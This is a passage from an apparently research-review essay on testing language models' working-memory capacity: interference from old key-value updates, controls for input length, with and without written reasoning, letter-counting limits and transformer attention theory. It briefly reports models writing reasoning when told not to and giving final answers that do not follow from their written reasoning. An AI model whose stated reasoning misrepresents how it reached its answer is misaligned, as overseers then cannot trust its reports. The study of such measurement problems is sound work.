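Repeating the analysis with another threshold is an easy check. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) fits power laws to results in five logical settings, from simple implications to statements with quantifiers such as "all" and "some". Lowering the accuracy threshold from 90% to 85% changed the exponents only slightly, from a range of 1.05–2.60 to 1.10–2.73, and left their order the same. This is reassuring, but the two thresholds are close together. Moving from 90% to 85% would not reveal the change in ranking in the example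 of models A and B.

### When the test is too short or the first step too hard

A test cannot measure a capacity beyond its highest load. The recall task had enough entities for only 24 pairs, so the highest possible k* was 24, and a model that reached it has a capacity of at least 24 pairs. The median across models can still be accurate if fewer than half of them reach the maximum, but the average would be too low, and so would the gap between the best and worst models. Excluding the models that reached 24 doesn't fix this, because it removes the ones with the highest capacities.

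A fitted curve is guesswork beyond the last tested load, so fitting one doesn't solve the problem. METR had this difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6, the model that came closest to the limit of its task set. Reasonable ways of fitting the curve gave 50% time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

Models at the other end struggle with a single pair. If a model's ceiling is 10% and chance is 4%, its K50 is the load at which recall falls to 7%. With 100 trials at each load, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, so the tester could hardly distinguish the midpoint from either the ceiling or chance. It would be better to report that the model failed the task than to report a capacity.

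Even a moderately low ceiling can reduce the number of pairs a model can handle at a required level of recall. Suppose chance is 4% and the required recall is 80%. Two models both have a K50 of 8 and a slope of 1.5, but one recalls a single pair 98% of the time and the other 90%. The first can handle three pairs and the second only two. A model with a ceiling of 75% cannot reach 80% even with one pair, however high its K50.

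In psychology experiments, people's accuracy can stay below 100% even on easy trials because their attention wanders. *Psychophysical measurements in children* explains that if participants lapse on 5% of trials, their accuracy levels off at 97.5%, since half of their guesses will be right. Forcing the fitted curve to reach 100% can badly distort its midpoint and slope. Researchers can avoid this by estimating the lapse rate as part of the fit, or by including some very easy trials to measure it. For a language model, trials with a single pair serve as these easy trials.

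Whether capacity appears to fall can depend on the choice of ceiling. In the September 2026 study, placing 256 tokens of filler between the list and the question lowered the 12 models' ceilings by a median of 14%, ranging from under 2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 54% for Pythia-410M. The typical model kept 54% of its K50 when measured against the ceiling without filler, but 96% when measured against the lower ceiling with filler.

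A worked example shows how both can be true. Suppose filler reduces a model's advantage over guessing by a quarter at every load. The curve keeps its shape, so K50, measured against the new ceiling, is still 8. But half of the original advantage is now two thirds of the new ceiling, and with a slope of 1.5, the model falls to that level at a load of about 5. This drop from 8 to 5 occurs because filler made every answer less reliable, including answers about a single pair, not because it displaced three pairs from memory.

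### From pairs to variables

A tester can apply the same definitions to questions that vary in the number of variables to relate, but the curves may be much less orderly. On the protein task from the REL benchmark, for example, GPT-5.2 did better with four mutations than with three, and worse than chance with five. If its score with two mutations is the ceiling, retained performance is about 11% with three mutations, 32% with four and −18% with five.

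GPT-5.2 first fails at three mutations whether the criterion is one half or one quarter, but with one quarter it passes again at four. A logistic curve can't rise after falling or go below zero, so fitting one would hide the two most interesting features of the results. Five levels, from two mutations to six, are also very little data for estimating a midpoint and a slope. A midpoint of 2.6 variables would describe only the curve, since no question can have 2.6 variables. For tasks like this, the scores at each level are more informative than a single capacity estimate.

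## Separating load from input length and interference

A model that recalls an item from a list of four pairs may fail with a list of 24 because it cannot keep 24 pairs distinct, because there is more text to search, or because more of that text resembles the right answer. In the recall task from September 2026, filler added text without adding pairs, but each extra pair still added both an item to hold and a competing answer. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, separated these two effects by adapting a method from psychology.

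The method measures proactive interference, in which earlier material disrupts memory for later material, as when someone who has just changed their password types the old one. In retroactive interference, newer material disrupts memory for older material.

### Two keys and three updates

The model reads a stream of pairs, each made up of a key and a value. Each key keeps coming back with a new value, and the model has to report its latest one. In this example, two keys get three updates each, counting the first value as an update:

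tool: hammer; fruit: pear; tool: saw; fruit: plum; tool: drill; fruit: fig

The right answers are "drill" and "fig". A model that gives "saw" as the tool has found the right key but returned an old value, which is the typical error under interference. If it gives "fig" as the tool, it has taken a value from the wrong key, and if it gives "spanner", it has made the value up.

A tester can make this example longer in several ways:

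| Version | Pairs in the input | Old values per key | Answers required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 keys, 3 updates each | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 keys, 6 updates each | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 keys, 3 updates each | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 keys, 3 updates each, but only 2 keys queried | 12 | 2 | 2 |

The three longer versions have the same number of pairs, so length cannot explain a difference between them. The first and last versions differ only in the extra text about keys the model can ignore.

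### What happens as updates accumulate

In their main experiment, Wang and Sun used 46 keys and gave each one between 3 and 400 updates, so the longest stream had 18,400 pairs. The score was the share of keys for which the model gave the latest value.

Accuracy fell roughly log-linearly, meaning each doubling of the number of updates lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. Going from 3 updates to 6 therefore lowered accuracy about as much as going from 200 to 400. The smallest models declined fastest. Medium-sized models started with perfect accuracy, but all except one had fallen to 0% by 400 updates. The largest models still did relatively well at that point, so the claim that accuracy declines towards zero in every model is partly an extrapolation.

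The same model could also seem to have a gradual or an abrupt limit depending on the order of the updates. Accuracy declined gradually when updates to different keys were randomly mixed. When the updates came in a strict sequence, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain number and then dropped to nearly zero.

The models ranged from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters and included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3. Testing ended on 5 May 2025. Among 30 open models, larger ones resisted interference better, but a model's maximum input length made no significant difference.

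### Two controls for length

In the first control, Wang and Sun kept the number of updates per key at 125 or 350 and varied the number of keys from 1 to 46. The model had to report all of them. Accuracy again fell log-linearly, but the input also got longer.

The second control kept the input the same length. The stream always had 46 keys, and the instructions named between 1 and 46 of them for the model to track and report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was nearly 100% with two keys but less than 5% with all 46.

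The two controls produced almost the same curves, even though their streams differed greatly in length. With 125 updates per key and two keys to report, the stream had 250 pairs in the first control and 5,750 in the second. This is strong evidence that length matters little here.

It is less clear that interference explains the fall in accuracy from two keys to 46. Wang and Sun conclude that the keys compete for a limited ability to resist interference. But each key had the same number of old values however many keys the model had to report, so the second control varied the number of answers without changing the competition for each one. Llama 4 Maverick coped with at least 124 old values per key when it had only two keys to report. It may have failed on 46 because it could not track them all, or because it had trouble producing such a long answer. A tester could distinguish these explanations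 by naming all 46 keys before the stream and asking for only two of them afterwards.

A similar problem affects their experiment with longer values, made by joining words, as in "AppleOrangeBanana". Every model's accuracy fell below 40% when values grew from one word to ten, and nearly every model's was below 5% at forty words. They attribute this to the same limited resource. But a model that copied each word correctly 91% of the time would get about 39% of ten-word values and about 2% of forty-word values entirely right, even without interference.

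### Telling a model to forget

People can deliberately disregard outdated information to some extent, so Wang and Sun tried inserting instructions such as one to forget all previous updates to a given key. At 100 updates, this changed accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and it made GPT-4.1 mini worse. When models erred, they now tended to choose values from just before the instruction, as if it had drawn attention to what they were supposed to forget.

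Asking models to work out where the answer would be did not help either, even though they correctly said that it would be at the end of the stream. This makes it unlikely that they had misunderstood the task, as the weaker models had in the N-back studies.

Inserting a fake exchange 120 updates before the end worked much better. In this exchange, a user asked for the current values and the assistant answered. A new request covering the remaining updates followed. With this reset, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it had at 30 to 45 without it. Accuracy still declined as updates accumulated, and the method is no use for tasks that require the earlier values later.

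### Removing the competition but keeping the text

A more direct control is to keep the old values in place but assign them to other variables. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) did this by changing only the variable names on the earlier lines. In the example above, "tool: saw" might become "bird: saw", so "saw" is still in the input but is no longer a value of "tool" that could be confused with the latest one.

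Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered almost perfectly when the variable had no old values. Its accuracy fell when they were present:

| Lines in the prompt | 2 old values | 8 old values |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91% | 51% |
| 40 | 85% | 45% |
| 80 | 70% | 38% |

In 331 of its 333 errors, the model gave an old value of the right variable. Input length had little effect on its own, but it made interference from old values more damaging, so a tester cannot treat the two effects as additive.

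The failures can occur in very short prompts. *Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026) asked models for one attribute of one person, such as their current mood, in prompts of a few hundred tokens at most. Mistral 7B was right only 44% of the time after 16 updates, and Phi-3.5 mini 62% after 8. Each answer was a single word, so neither long inputs nor long answers caused the errors.

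In that study, however, Qwen2.5-7B was still at least 96% accurate after 32 updates, although it was only 51% accurate with eight old values in Guo and colleagues' shortest prompts. The values were words in one study and whole numbers in the other, and the surrounding text also differed. Any limit on how many old values a model can handle therefore applies only to the set-up in which it was measured.

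*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested the effect of length by adding filler unrelated to the question. The model had to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and report the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed at 96–100% even with 32,000 tokens of random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. It fell to 11–21% when the filler consisted of other sentences about secret codes.

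That drop exaggerates the effect of interference. Some of those sentences gave a different code for the same river, and the question did not specify which one to report, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the five small models tested were 97–100% accurate if no other sentence mentioned the river and 25–52% accurate if at least one did. The first result is more useful because it means that sentences in the same format barely reduced accuracy when they did not mention the river.

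Attention weights help explain why rival values matter more than filler. The weights are shares of a total, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. If the latest value gets ten times as much weight as each old value, ten old values together get as much weight as the latest one. An irrelevant word might get only a ten-thousandth of the latest value's weight, in which case it would take 10,000 such words to match it. This is only an illustration, since a real model combines many attention calculations across its layers, and researchers have to intervene inside the network to find out which ones cause the errors.

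Length may matter more in tasks that involve more than finding a fact. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, Liu found that adding about 4,000 tokens of ordinary filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score only from 59.1% to 57.5%, but adding the same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%. A tester therefore needs to check how more than one kind of filler affects performance on the chosen task.

### Interference from earlier and later material

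*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) compared the two kinds of interference in 39 models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Llama models. Each model read a stream in which 46 keys had between 3 and 300 values each, then had to give either the first or the latest value of each key. Both conditions used the same streams, so they had the same length and the same competing values.

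With three values per key, the models averaged about 94% on both first and latest values. With 300, they averaged 25% on first values and 3% on latest values. Across all loads combined, every model did better on first values, so earlier material interfered with later material more than the reverse.

This is the opposite of the usual result in people, where newer pairs interfere with memory of older ones more than the reverse. The comparison is loose because the human pattern depends on the design of the experiment and Chattaraj and Raj did not test any people. A person's memory of the first value has also had longer to fade, while a model still has the whole stream in its input.

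Some of the scores are hard to explain by interference. Llama 3.2 3B got 0% of first values right with three values per key but 76% with 300. On latest values, o1 scored 22.0 overall out of about 188, the score a model would get by always being right with three values and always wrong with ten or more. But it gave first values perfectly even with 300 per key. A consistent misreading of the task or a fault in the scoring seems more likely than such a sudden loss of memory. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 on first values and 170.3 on latest values, so the large average gap between the two does not appear in every model.

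Chattaraj and Raj attribute the gap to a bias towards early tokens. A general bias of this kind cannot explain all the results, because studies disagree about which old values models return by mistake. In Chattaraj and Raj's results with three values per key, wrong answers about the latest value came mostly from the beginning of the stream. Guo and colleagues found that models tended to return the most recent old values. In Wang and Sun's experiments, wrong answers came from shortly before the latest value when there were few updates, and spread to much earlier values as updates accumulated.

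### Results from newer models

The simplest version of the test is now easy for some models. Guo and colleagues gave models a conversation in which one item had 256 old values and asked for its current value. GPT-4o was right on at most 4 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right on all 36. The latter two wrote out their reasoning and had a much larger token allowance, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better memory.

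Newer models still often failed on a harder version, where they read a log of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots and had to say which item ended up in a given slot. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 9 of 40 logs and Claude Opus 4.8 on 18, though 9 of Opus's failures came from reaching its output limit. When the prompt listed the final contents of the slots, both models were right every time.

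Interference may not be the cause of the errors. Following an item through the log takes a long chain of steps, and one slip is enough to make the answer wrong. In one failure, Opus 4.8 traced the item correctly through 210 moves and then misread the next. When the researchers cancelled the irrelevant operations in four trial logs that GPT-5.6 Sol had got wrong, it answered correctly every time. But this also made the relevant operations easier to find, so it reduced searching as well as interference.

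A related test from OpenAI hides eight similar passages in a long conversation and asks for a particular one. According to the software developer Simon Willison, GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of up to a million. Eight competing passages are far fewer than 256 or 400, but the result makes it hard to argue that language models inevitably confuse similar items in long inputs.

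### Interference in a test of variables

Competition can therefore limit recall long before the input reaches the model's maximum length, at least in older and smaller models. But none of these tests measures how many variables a model can relate in a single step. Reporting the latest values of 46 keys is a series of binary look-ups, like recalling pairs from a list. A model could fail this task and still be able to combine four variables when nothing else in the input resembles them.

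Interference can still distort a test of how many variables a model can reason about at once. Suppose the question is whether John played soccer at the school on Monday. Facts that match three of the four details, such as John playing soccer at the school on Tuesday, are strong competitors. A question about only two details may have fewer or weaker competitors, so a drop in accuracy from two variables to four could come from the near matches rather than the added variables.

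To check this, a tester could keep the four-variable question and the total number of facts the same, but replace some of the near matches with facts about other people and games. At least one near match for each detail would have to remain so that the answer still depended on all four. If accuracy rose sharply, competition from the near matches would explain much of the difficulty. If it stayed low, the tester would have more reason to suspect the number of variables.

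## Deciding whether the model may write out its working

It is much easier for a model to work out whether John played soccer at the school on Monday if it can write out its working, because it can narrow down the facts one detail at a time. A correct answer would then not show that the model can relate four variables at once, so a test of that ability has to make the model answer immediately. Testers who want to know how well the model performs in practice should let it write, because people usually use models that way.

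Requiring an immediate answer tests what the model can compute in one forward pass, or in a few if the answer is several tokens long. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* quantifies this kind of limit. Opaque serial depth, an idea from Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through readable text.

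A model that writes out its working can solve problems with more variables than it can consider at once. A test that allows written working therefore also measures how well the model chooses steps, carries them out and finds the results again. A tester can run the same questions with and without written working and compare the scores, but models sometimes write out their working when told not to, and sometimes write it without using it to reach their answer.

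### Enforcing each condition

The simplest method is to ask for written reasoning in one condition and not in the other. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) did this with three tasks in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*. In one task, one person holds an apple, another holds a banana and a third holds nothing, and they swap with each other up to ten times. The model must then say what one of them is holding, so guessing is right about a third of the time.

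| Model | Reasoning requested? | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 5 swaps | 10 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 62% | 45% | 31% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 84% | 47% | 35% | 36% |
| Llama 3 70B | No | 100% | 58% | 32% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B | Yes | 100% | 72% | 82% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | No | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Rezaee and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o was writing out its reasoning unasked, which may be why it seems not to need written reasoning. On a related task, where people swap places in a line, its answers got longer as the number of swaps increased, with a correlation of 0.85 when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning and 0.91 when it did. A later result in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) supports this conclusion. When told to return only a number, two versions of GPT-4o lost track of four objects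 after about five and seven swaps.

The condition with reasoning was also flawed. In its prompt, the "reasoning" in the worked example for swapping was only "Considering all the previous swaps, Person B is now holding banana." A model that copied this style would write a conclusion and no steps, so GPT-3.5's low scores are weak evidence that writing out the steps would not have helped it.

A strict limit on response length leaves the model less room to write out its working, but it can make a capable model look incapable. If the model begins with an explanation, the limit cuts it off before it reaches the answer. The tester should therefore report how many responses hit the limit.

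Many newer models have a setting that turns reasoning off, but it does not always work. Dai and Fan compared 90 models with the setting on and off and used token counts to check whether it had taken effect. In eight cases the provider ignored the request to turn reasoning off. One version of DeepSeek R1 used about 3,500 tokens per question either way. Five other models did not reason under either setting. Only the remaining 77 could be used to compare performance with and without reasoning.

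Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, designed prompts so that the first word of the reply reveals the model's answer. A prompt might tell the model to reply in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5 and in English if it is smaller, and then ask an unrelated question. The model has to solve the problem before it starts writing, and it can write only ten tokens. They excluded reasoning models, which could work out the right language in their hidden reasoning. GPT-4.5 scored highest of the 18 models they tested, at about 75%.

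In the main test, however, English was always wrong, so a model that switched language every time would have scored 100%. The average score was 86.5% on a smaller test in which English was always right. This rules out constant switching, but models usually reply in the language of the prompt, so they could do well on the smaller test without solving anything. A better design would mix the two kinds of question and report the score on each. Hagendorff and Fabi accept that they cannot rule out shortcuts.

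Some recent models do slightly better on maths problems when the prompt contains meaningless filler, such as a count to 300, before the answer. Prompts for questions with few variables should therefore be as long as prompts for questions with many, even when the model must answer immediately.

### The same sums with and without steps

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, tested 18 models on short lists of changes to three people's points. In one example, Leo starts with 15 points, James with 18 and Carol with 15. Carol gives Leo 2 points, then Leo loses 2 and then another 3, so he ends with 15 + 2 − 2 − 3 = 12.

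The main test had 60 such questions, with three, five or seven changes each. The researchers excluded any question where the person's final score equalled the starting score, so a model could not succeed by copying the starting score. Without written steps, the answer could be at most 16 tokens long and had to contain exactly one whole number. With written steps, the prompt asked the model to think step by step and put its answer on the last line, and the limit was 512 tokens.

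These changes to the prompt, limit and scoring could each affect the results, so the researchers also tried some of them separately:

| Prompt | Token limit | Number that counts | Correct out of 1,080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the final number | 16 | The only one | 342 (31.7%) |
| Only the final number | 16 | The last one | 355 (32.9%) |
| Only the final number, reworded | 16 | The only one | 430 (39.8%) |
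| Only the final number | 512 | The only one | 342 (31.7%) |
| Only the final number | 512 | The last one | 550 (50.9%) |
| Steps, then the answer | 512 | The last one | 950 (88.0%) |

When the prompt did not request steps, the larger limit produced 195 extra correct answers. Of these, 191 came from four models that did not follow the prompt and hit the 16-token limit on most questions: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen3-4B and Falcon3-3B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 out of 60 to 60 out of 60, so its zero reflected the answer format and not its ability to add.

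Without these four models, accuracy rose from 38.7% on immediate answers to 84.6% with written steps, so writing out steps did help the models that followed the instructions. The gain was large even for some fairly strong models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which went from 31 correct answers to 60. GPT-5.2 had less room to improve because it already got 56 right without steps.

All 18 models were less accurate on the main test than on single sums, where they averaged 84.9%, so basic arithmetic was not the main problem. Accuracy on immediate answers fell from 44.4% with three changes to 0.8% with 100. At 100 changes, 329 of the 360 answers contained exactly one number, and 326 of those were wrong, so most failures were wrong answers rather than formatting errors.

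The length of the list also explained only part of the errors. Hou and colleagues also asked for the final scores of four people after lists of 12 changes. Of the correctly formatted answers, 65% were wrong when the changes affected those four people, compared with 26% when the changes affected only other people and left the four scores unchanged.

Small changes in wording still had large effects. On another set of 30 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got none right with the original prompt and 27 right with a more casual one, although both prompts asked for a number and had the same 16-token limit. Hou and colleagues do not interpret low scores on immediate answers as evidence of a fixed capacity.

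A model can keep a running total here, as in REL's row sums, so this doesn't test how many variables it can relate either. The order of the changes doesn't matter, so a model could also add them up together instead of one after another. Swaps are a stricter test of successive steps because changing their order usually changes the result.

### Counting identical letters

In the tests of points and swaps, written steps can help because every line of the list is different. Dai and Fan removed this advantage by having models count repetitions of the letter "a", separated by commas. They tested 205 models, many with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 296 measurements. Models could not use tools, and each answer was limited to 8,192 tokens, including any reasoning.

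Each measurement started with one letter and added one at a time. Most models made an occasional slip well before they started failing regularly, so the first error would have been a poor measure of capacity. Dai and Fan instead looked for the best place to split the results into a part where the model was usually right and a part where it was usually wrong. For each possible split, they calculated how well two constant success rates explained the results:

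log-likelihood = c₁ ln p₁ + w₁ ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + w₂ ln(1 − p₂)

Here c₁ and w₁ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers before the split, and p₁ is the share that were correct. c₂, w₂ and p₂ are the same quantities for the answers after the split. The split has to leave p₁ above one half and p₂ below one half.

Suppose a model is right at every length up to 10 except 4, and wrong at every length from 11 to 16 except 13. The best split is after 10, with 9 out of 10 correct before it and 1 out of 6 after it. This split has a log-likelihood of −5.95, compared with −10.59 for a single success rate of 10 out of 16. The improvement of 4.6 exceeds the required threshold, which is the natural logarithm of the number of answers (2.8 for 16 answers), so the model's counting capacity is 10, even though it first failed at 4.

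Every model with a clear result eventually lost count. The median capacity was 50 letters and the highest was 627, well below the test's limit of 3,000. The models lost count abruptly. When Dai and Fan repeated the test around the point of failure for ten models, accuracy typically fell from 80% to 20% over a range about a tenth as wide as the model's capacity. For Claude Fable 5, with a capacity of 317, this drop occurred between 313 and 345 letters.

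Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4 had the highest capacity, 627, while the later Claude Opus 5 reached 179 without reasoning and 132 with it. Median capacity rose 1.6-fold, from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those from 2026, while the median length of input that models accept grew about 80-fold. But the 2023 median comes from only four models. From 2024, when the median was 27, to 2026, capacity roughly doubled.

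The errors often followed a pattern. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 wrong answers. It made the same error in 31 of 62 wrong answers when it had to write the number in words, so the mistake did not come from writing out the final number. Its last digit was nearly always right, so it had evidently kept part of the count.

### Why notes did not help

Turning reasoning on did not change the median capacity across the 77 valid pairs, although the typical model used 224 times as many tokens. The change was between −3 and +7 letters for half the pairs.

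Some models gained a lot from reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2 could count only 12 letters without it and at least 70 with it. Sixteen models with reasoning on ran out of tokens before reaching a clear limit, so Dai and Fan tested them again with four times as many tokens. This raised the median gain from zero to one letter, but ten of the sixteen still had no clear limit.

Dai and Fan argue that notes help only when the model can match a running value to a place in the input that it can find again. After a swap between locations B and C, a model can write "red is now at C" and look for the next line in the list. When counting a row of identical letters, it can write "37 so far", but nothing in the text identifies the 38th letter, so it would have to count again from the beginning to find its place.

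Results from three models supported this account on tasks with distinct lines. Claude Sonnet 5, which could count only 89 letters, followed a chain of almost 300 instructions of the form "this word points to that word". GPT-5.6 Terra, which could count 115 letters, applied a table of rules to sequences of 320 words with 97% accuracy. But Gemini 3.7 Flash, which could count 352 letters, lost track of a running total after 276 changes, so being able to write down a value does not guarantee a longer limit.

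A comparison with object tracking is more direct. Dai and Fan tested 13 models on letters and on swaps between four objects, with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, 12 of them could track more swaps, and the median improvement was 4.6-fold. Their counting capacity increased only 1.07-fold. These are some of the results:

| Model | Letters, reasoning off | Letters, reasoning on | Swaps, reasoning off | Swaps, reasoning on |
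|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 | 97 | At least 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 364 | 364 | 46 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 | 4 | At least 700 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 | 4 | Roughly 300 |

Most of the results with reasoning on are lower bounds or uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the only one of the 13 models that reached a clear limit on swaps under both conditions, and it gained nothing from reasoning. The difference between the two tasks is convincing, but its size is not well established.

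The final answer often did not follow from the written reasoning. This was true of 434 of the 697 wrong answers with reasoning that Dai and Fan examined, and of some correct ones. One model stopped counting at 93, wrote that it would "settle on 198", and was right. In other cases, the model copied out the letters and counted its copy, but stopped too early or carried on too long.

The result of a separate copying test is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation. Claude Sonnet 5 could exactly copy a row of up to 448 letters, five times as many as it could count, so it must have had some way of keeping its place or knowing when to stop. If it could number each letter as it copied, it should be able to count well beyond 89. Adding numbers might disrupt the copying, but the study did not test this. The study did not try many prompts, and none of those it tried raised the number of letters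 the model could count.

### Different symbols and a second task

A model that counted items in the abstract would do equally well with any symbol. Dai and Fan tried 11 combinations of symbol and separator on 16 models. Here are some of the capacities:

| Model | "a" and commas | "aa" and commas | "汉" and commas | "a" and § signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off | 370 | 428 | 53 | 42 |
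| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 293 | 214 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 189 | 171 | 219 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning on | 89 | 84 | 69 | 19 |

The number of tokens does not explain these differences. They are also larger than the chance variation between tests, which can make a single result differ by 20–30% from others for the same model.

Even so, models that did well with one format usually did well with others. Differences between models accounted for about 77% of the variation in the logarithm of capacity, and differences between formats for about 6%. The rest reflected chance and the way particular formats affected particular models. Among six open models with more similar capacities, the model accounted for 39% and the format for 30%. A counting score can therefore separate models that count very well from those that count very poorly, but it is weak evidence of a small difference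 between two models.

Psychologists sometimes give people two tasks at once to find out whether both draw on the same limited capacity. If they do, adding the second task should make the first harder. Dai and Fan tried this by placing another task before the letters and asking for both answers. The extra task was either following a chain of words or applying a rule to a row or grid of digits. They also used two easy control tasks of similar length: a grid with the answer printed next to it and a reading question.

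They repeated each combination five times with two models. The table gives counting capacity as a share of what the model managed with no extra task:

| Extra task | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Control: grid with printed answer | 91% | 93% |
| Control: reading question | 103% | 90% |
| Chain of words | 93% | 67% |
| Rule applied to a row | 108% | 92% |
| Rule applied to a grid | 81% | 89% |

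The chain's effect clearly differs from that of the controls only for Claude Sonnet 5. Gemini's drop to 81% could easily be chance, since its capacity varied widely between repetitions and did not differ significantly from the 91% with the matched control. A single test can be misleading. The row task seemed to cut counting capacity by 36% and 28% when the researchers first tried it once per model, but the effect disappeared when they repeated it.

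The chain also had an odd effect on Claude Sonnet 5, whose measured capacity was between 62 and 64 in all five tests. It had once stopped at 64 with no extra task and at 63 with the reading question. The chain may have made an existing weak point fail every time, rather than using up capacity that counting needs. Dai and Fan say their results cannot distinguish a shared capacity from other kinds of interference.

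A dual-task test also requires a second task the model can do. Three small open models got at most 7% of the row and grid questions right when they had to answer immediately, so there was no reason to think they were doing two tasks at once.

### Does counting predict performance on longer work?

Dai and Fan suggest that counting measures an ability they call task modelling, which means keeping a running summary that every step contributes to and no single token records. An AI system working on a long project might need this ability to keep track of everything it has tried.

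Their main evidence is a correlation between how far a model can count and its METR time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. Across 24 models, the correlation was 0.74 after controlling for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Among models of similar general ability, those that could count further tended to complete longer tasks. The correlation remained statistically significant after they corrected for having searched through 66 benchmarks.

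It is less clear that counting improves predictions. When the researchers predicted results for companies left out of the fit, the index explained 90% of the variation in time horizons with counting and 81% without it. But when they resampled the models to estimate the uncertainty, the gain ranged from −24 to +30 percentage points. Hou and colleagues found that their scores for immediate answers correlated with a benchmark of tool use, but they also could not show that the correlation was stronger than the one for single sums.

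Results within the Claude Opus family are also discouraging. METR's time horizon for Opus rose from 100 to 719 minutes over four releases, while counting capacity stayed around 600 letters. METR's results did not include the later Opus models, which could count only 109 to 179 letters. If those models have longer time horizons, the correlation between counting capacity and time horizon will weaken.

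It is also unclear why a limit on counting identical letters should matter to systems that can keep notes about distinct events. Dai and Fan speculate that a model has to reread its notes and combine them at each step, so the limit measured without writing might restrict how many notes it can use. They suggest testing this by varying the length of the notes. They do not claim that good counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks.

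### Small steps and hard mathematics

*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra was not in the counting study, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, began miscounting at about 95 letters with or without reasoning.

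These results are compatible because a mathematical argument has parts that a model can name and find again. Once the model has proved an intermediate result, it can use that result without repeating the proof, much as a physicist can use force without thinking about distance and time. People can relate only about four variables at once, and they have proved very difficult theorems in the same way. A limit on each step affects how finely a model has to divide a problem, but it does not cap what the model can achieve over many steps.

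The interaction problems that the academics could not solve illustrate this. A five-way interaction has 32 bars. A model that has their heights as numbers can subtract them in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get 8, and continue until one number is left. This takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers and their difference. If the model can write out its working, the problem mostly tests whether it has learned the method and keeps its results in order.

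Asking the same questions with and without written working would help to explain a model's failures. If only the immediate answers get worse as the number of variables increases, the limit is on what the model can combine in a few forward passes. If both get worse, the model may be choosing poor steps, making mistakes in its notes or misunderstanding the question.

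## What attention can compute about pairs and triples

If a model's immediate answers get worse as the number of variables increases, the cause may be that attention compares tokens two at a time, which could make it hard to relate three things. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, proved that a single layer has trouble with one kind of three-way problem, searching a list for three numbers that fit together. Most capacity tests specify which variables to relate, so it is less clear that the proof applies to them.

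### One score for each pair of tokens

For each token, attention computes three short lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To compare two tokens, it multiplies the query of one by the key of the other, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. It then averages the tokens' values, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores. Each layer has several heads, which do this in parallel with different queries, keys and values.

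The attention score for a pair of tokens depends only on those two tokens. A third token can reduce the pair's share of the attention weight, but it cannot raise the pair's score.

### Match2 and Match3

Sanford and colleagues compared two tasks on a list of whole numbers. In Match2, the model has to decide for each number whether some other number adds to it to make a multiple of M. In Match3, it has to decide whether some two others do. Here are the answers for the list 3, 5, 8, 12, 17 when M is 20:

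| Number | Match2 | Match3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes, with 17 | Yes, with 5 and 12 |
| 5 | No | Yes, with 3 and 12 |
| 8 | Yes, with 12 | No |
| 12 | Yes, with 8 | Yes, with 3 and 5 |
| 17 | Yes, with 3 | No |

The same number can count more than once under the formal definition, but that makes no difference in this list. Each number here has four possible partners in Match2 and six possible pairs of partners in Match3. In a list of 1,000 numbers, each has 999 possible partners and 498,501 possible pairs of partners.

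A single attention head can solve Match2. The trick is to choose queries and keys that place the numbers around a circle, so that the score for two numbers x and y is

score = cos(2π(x + y) / M)

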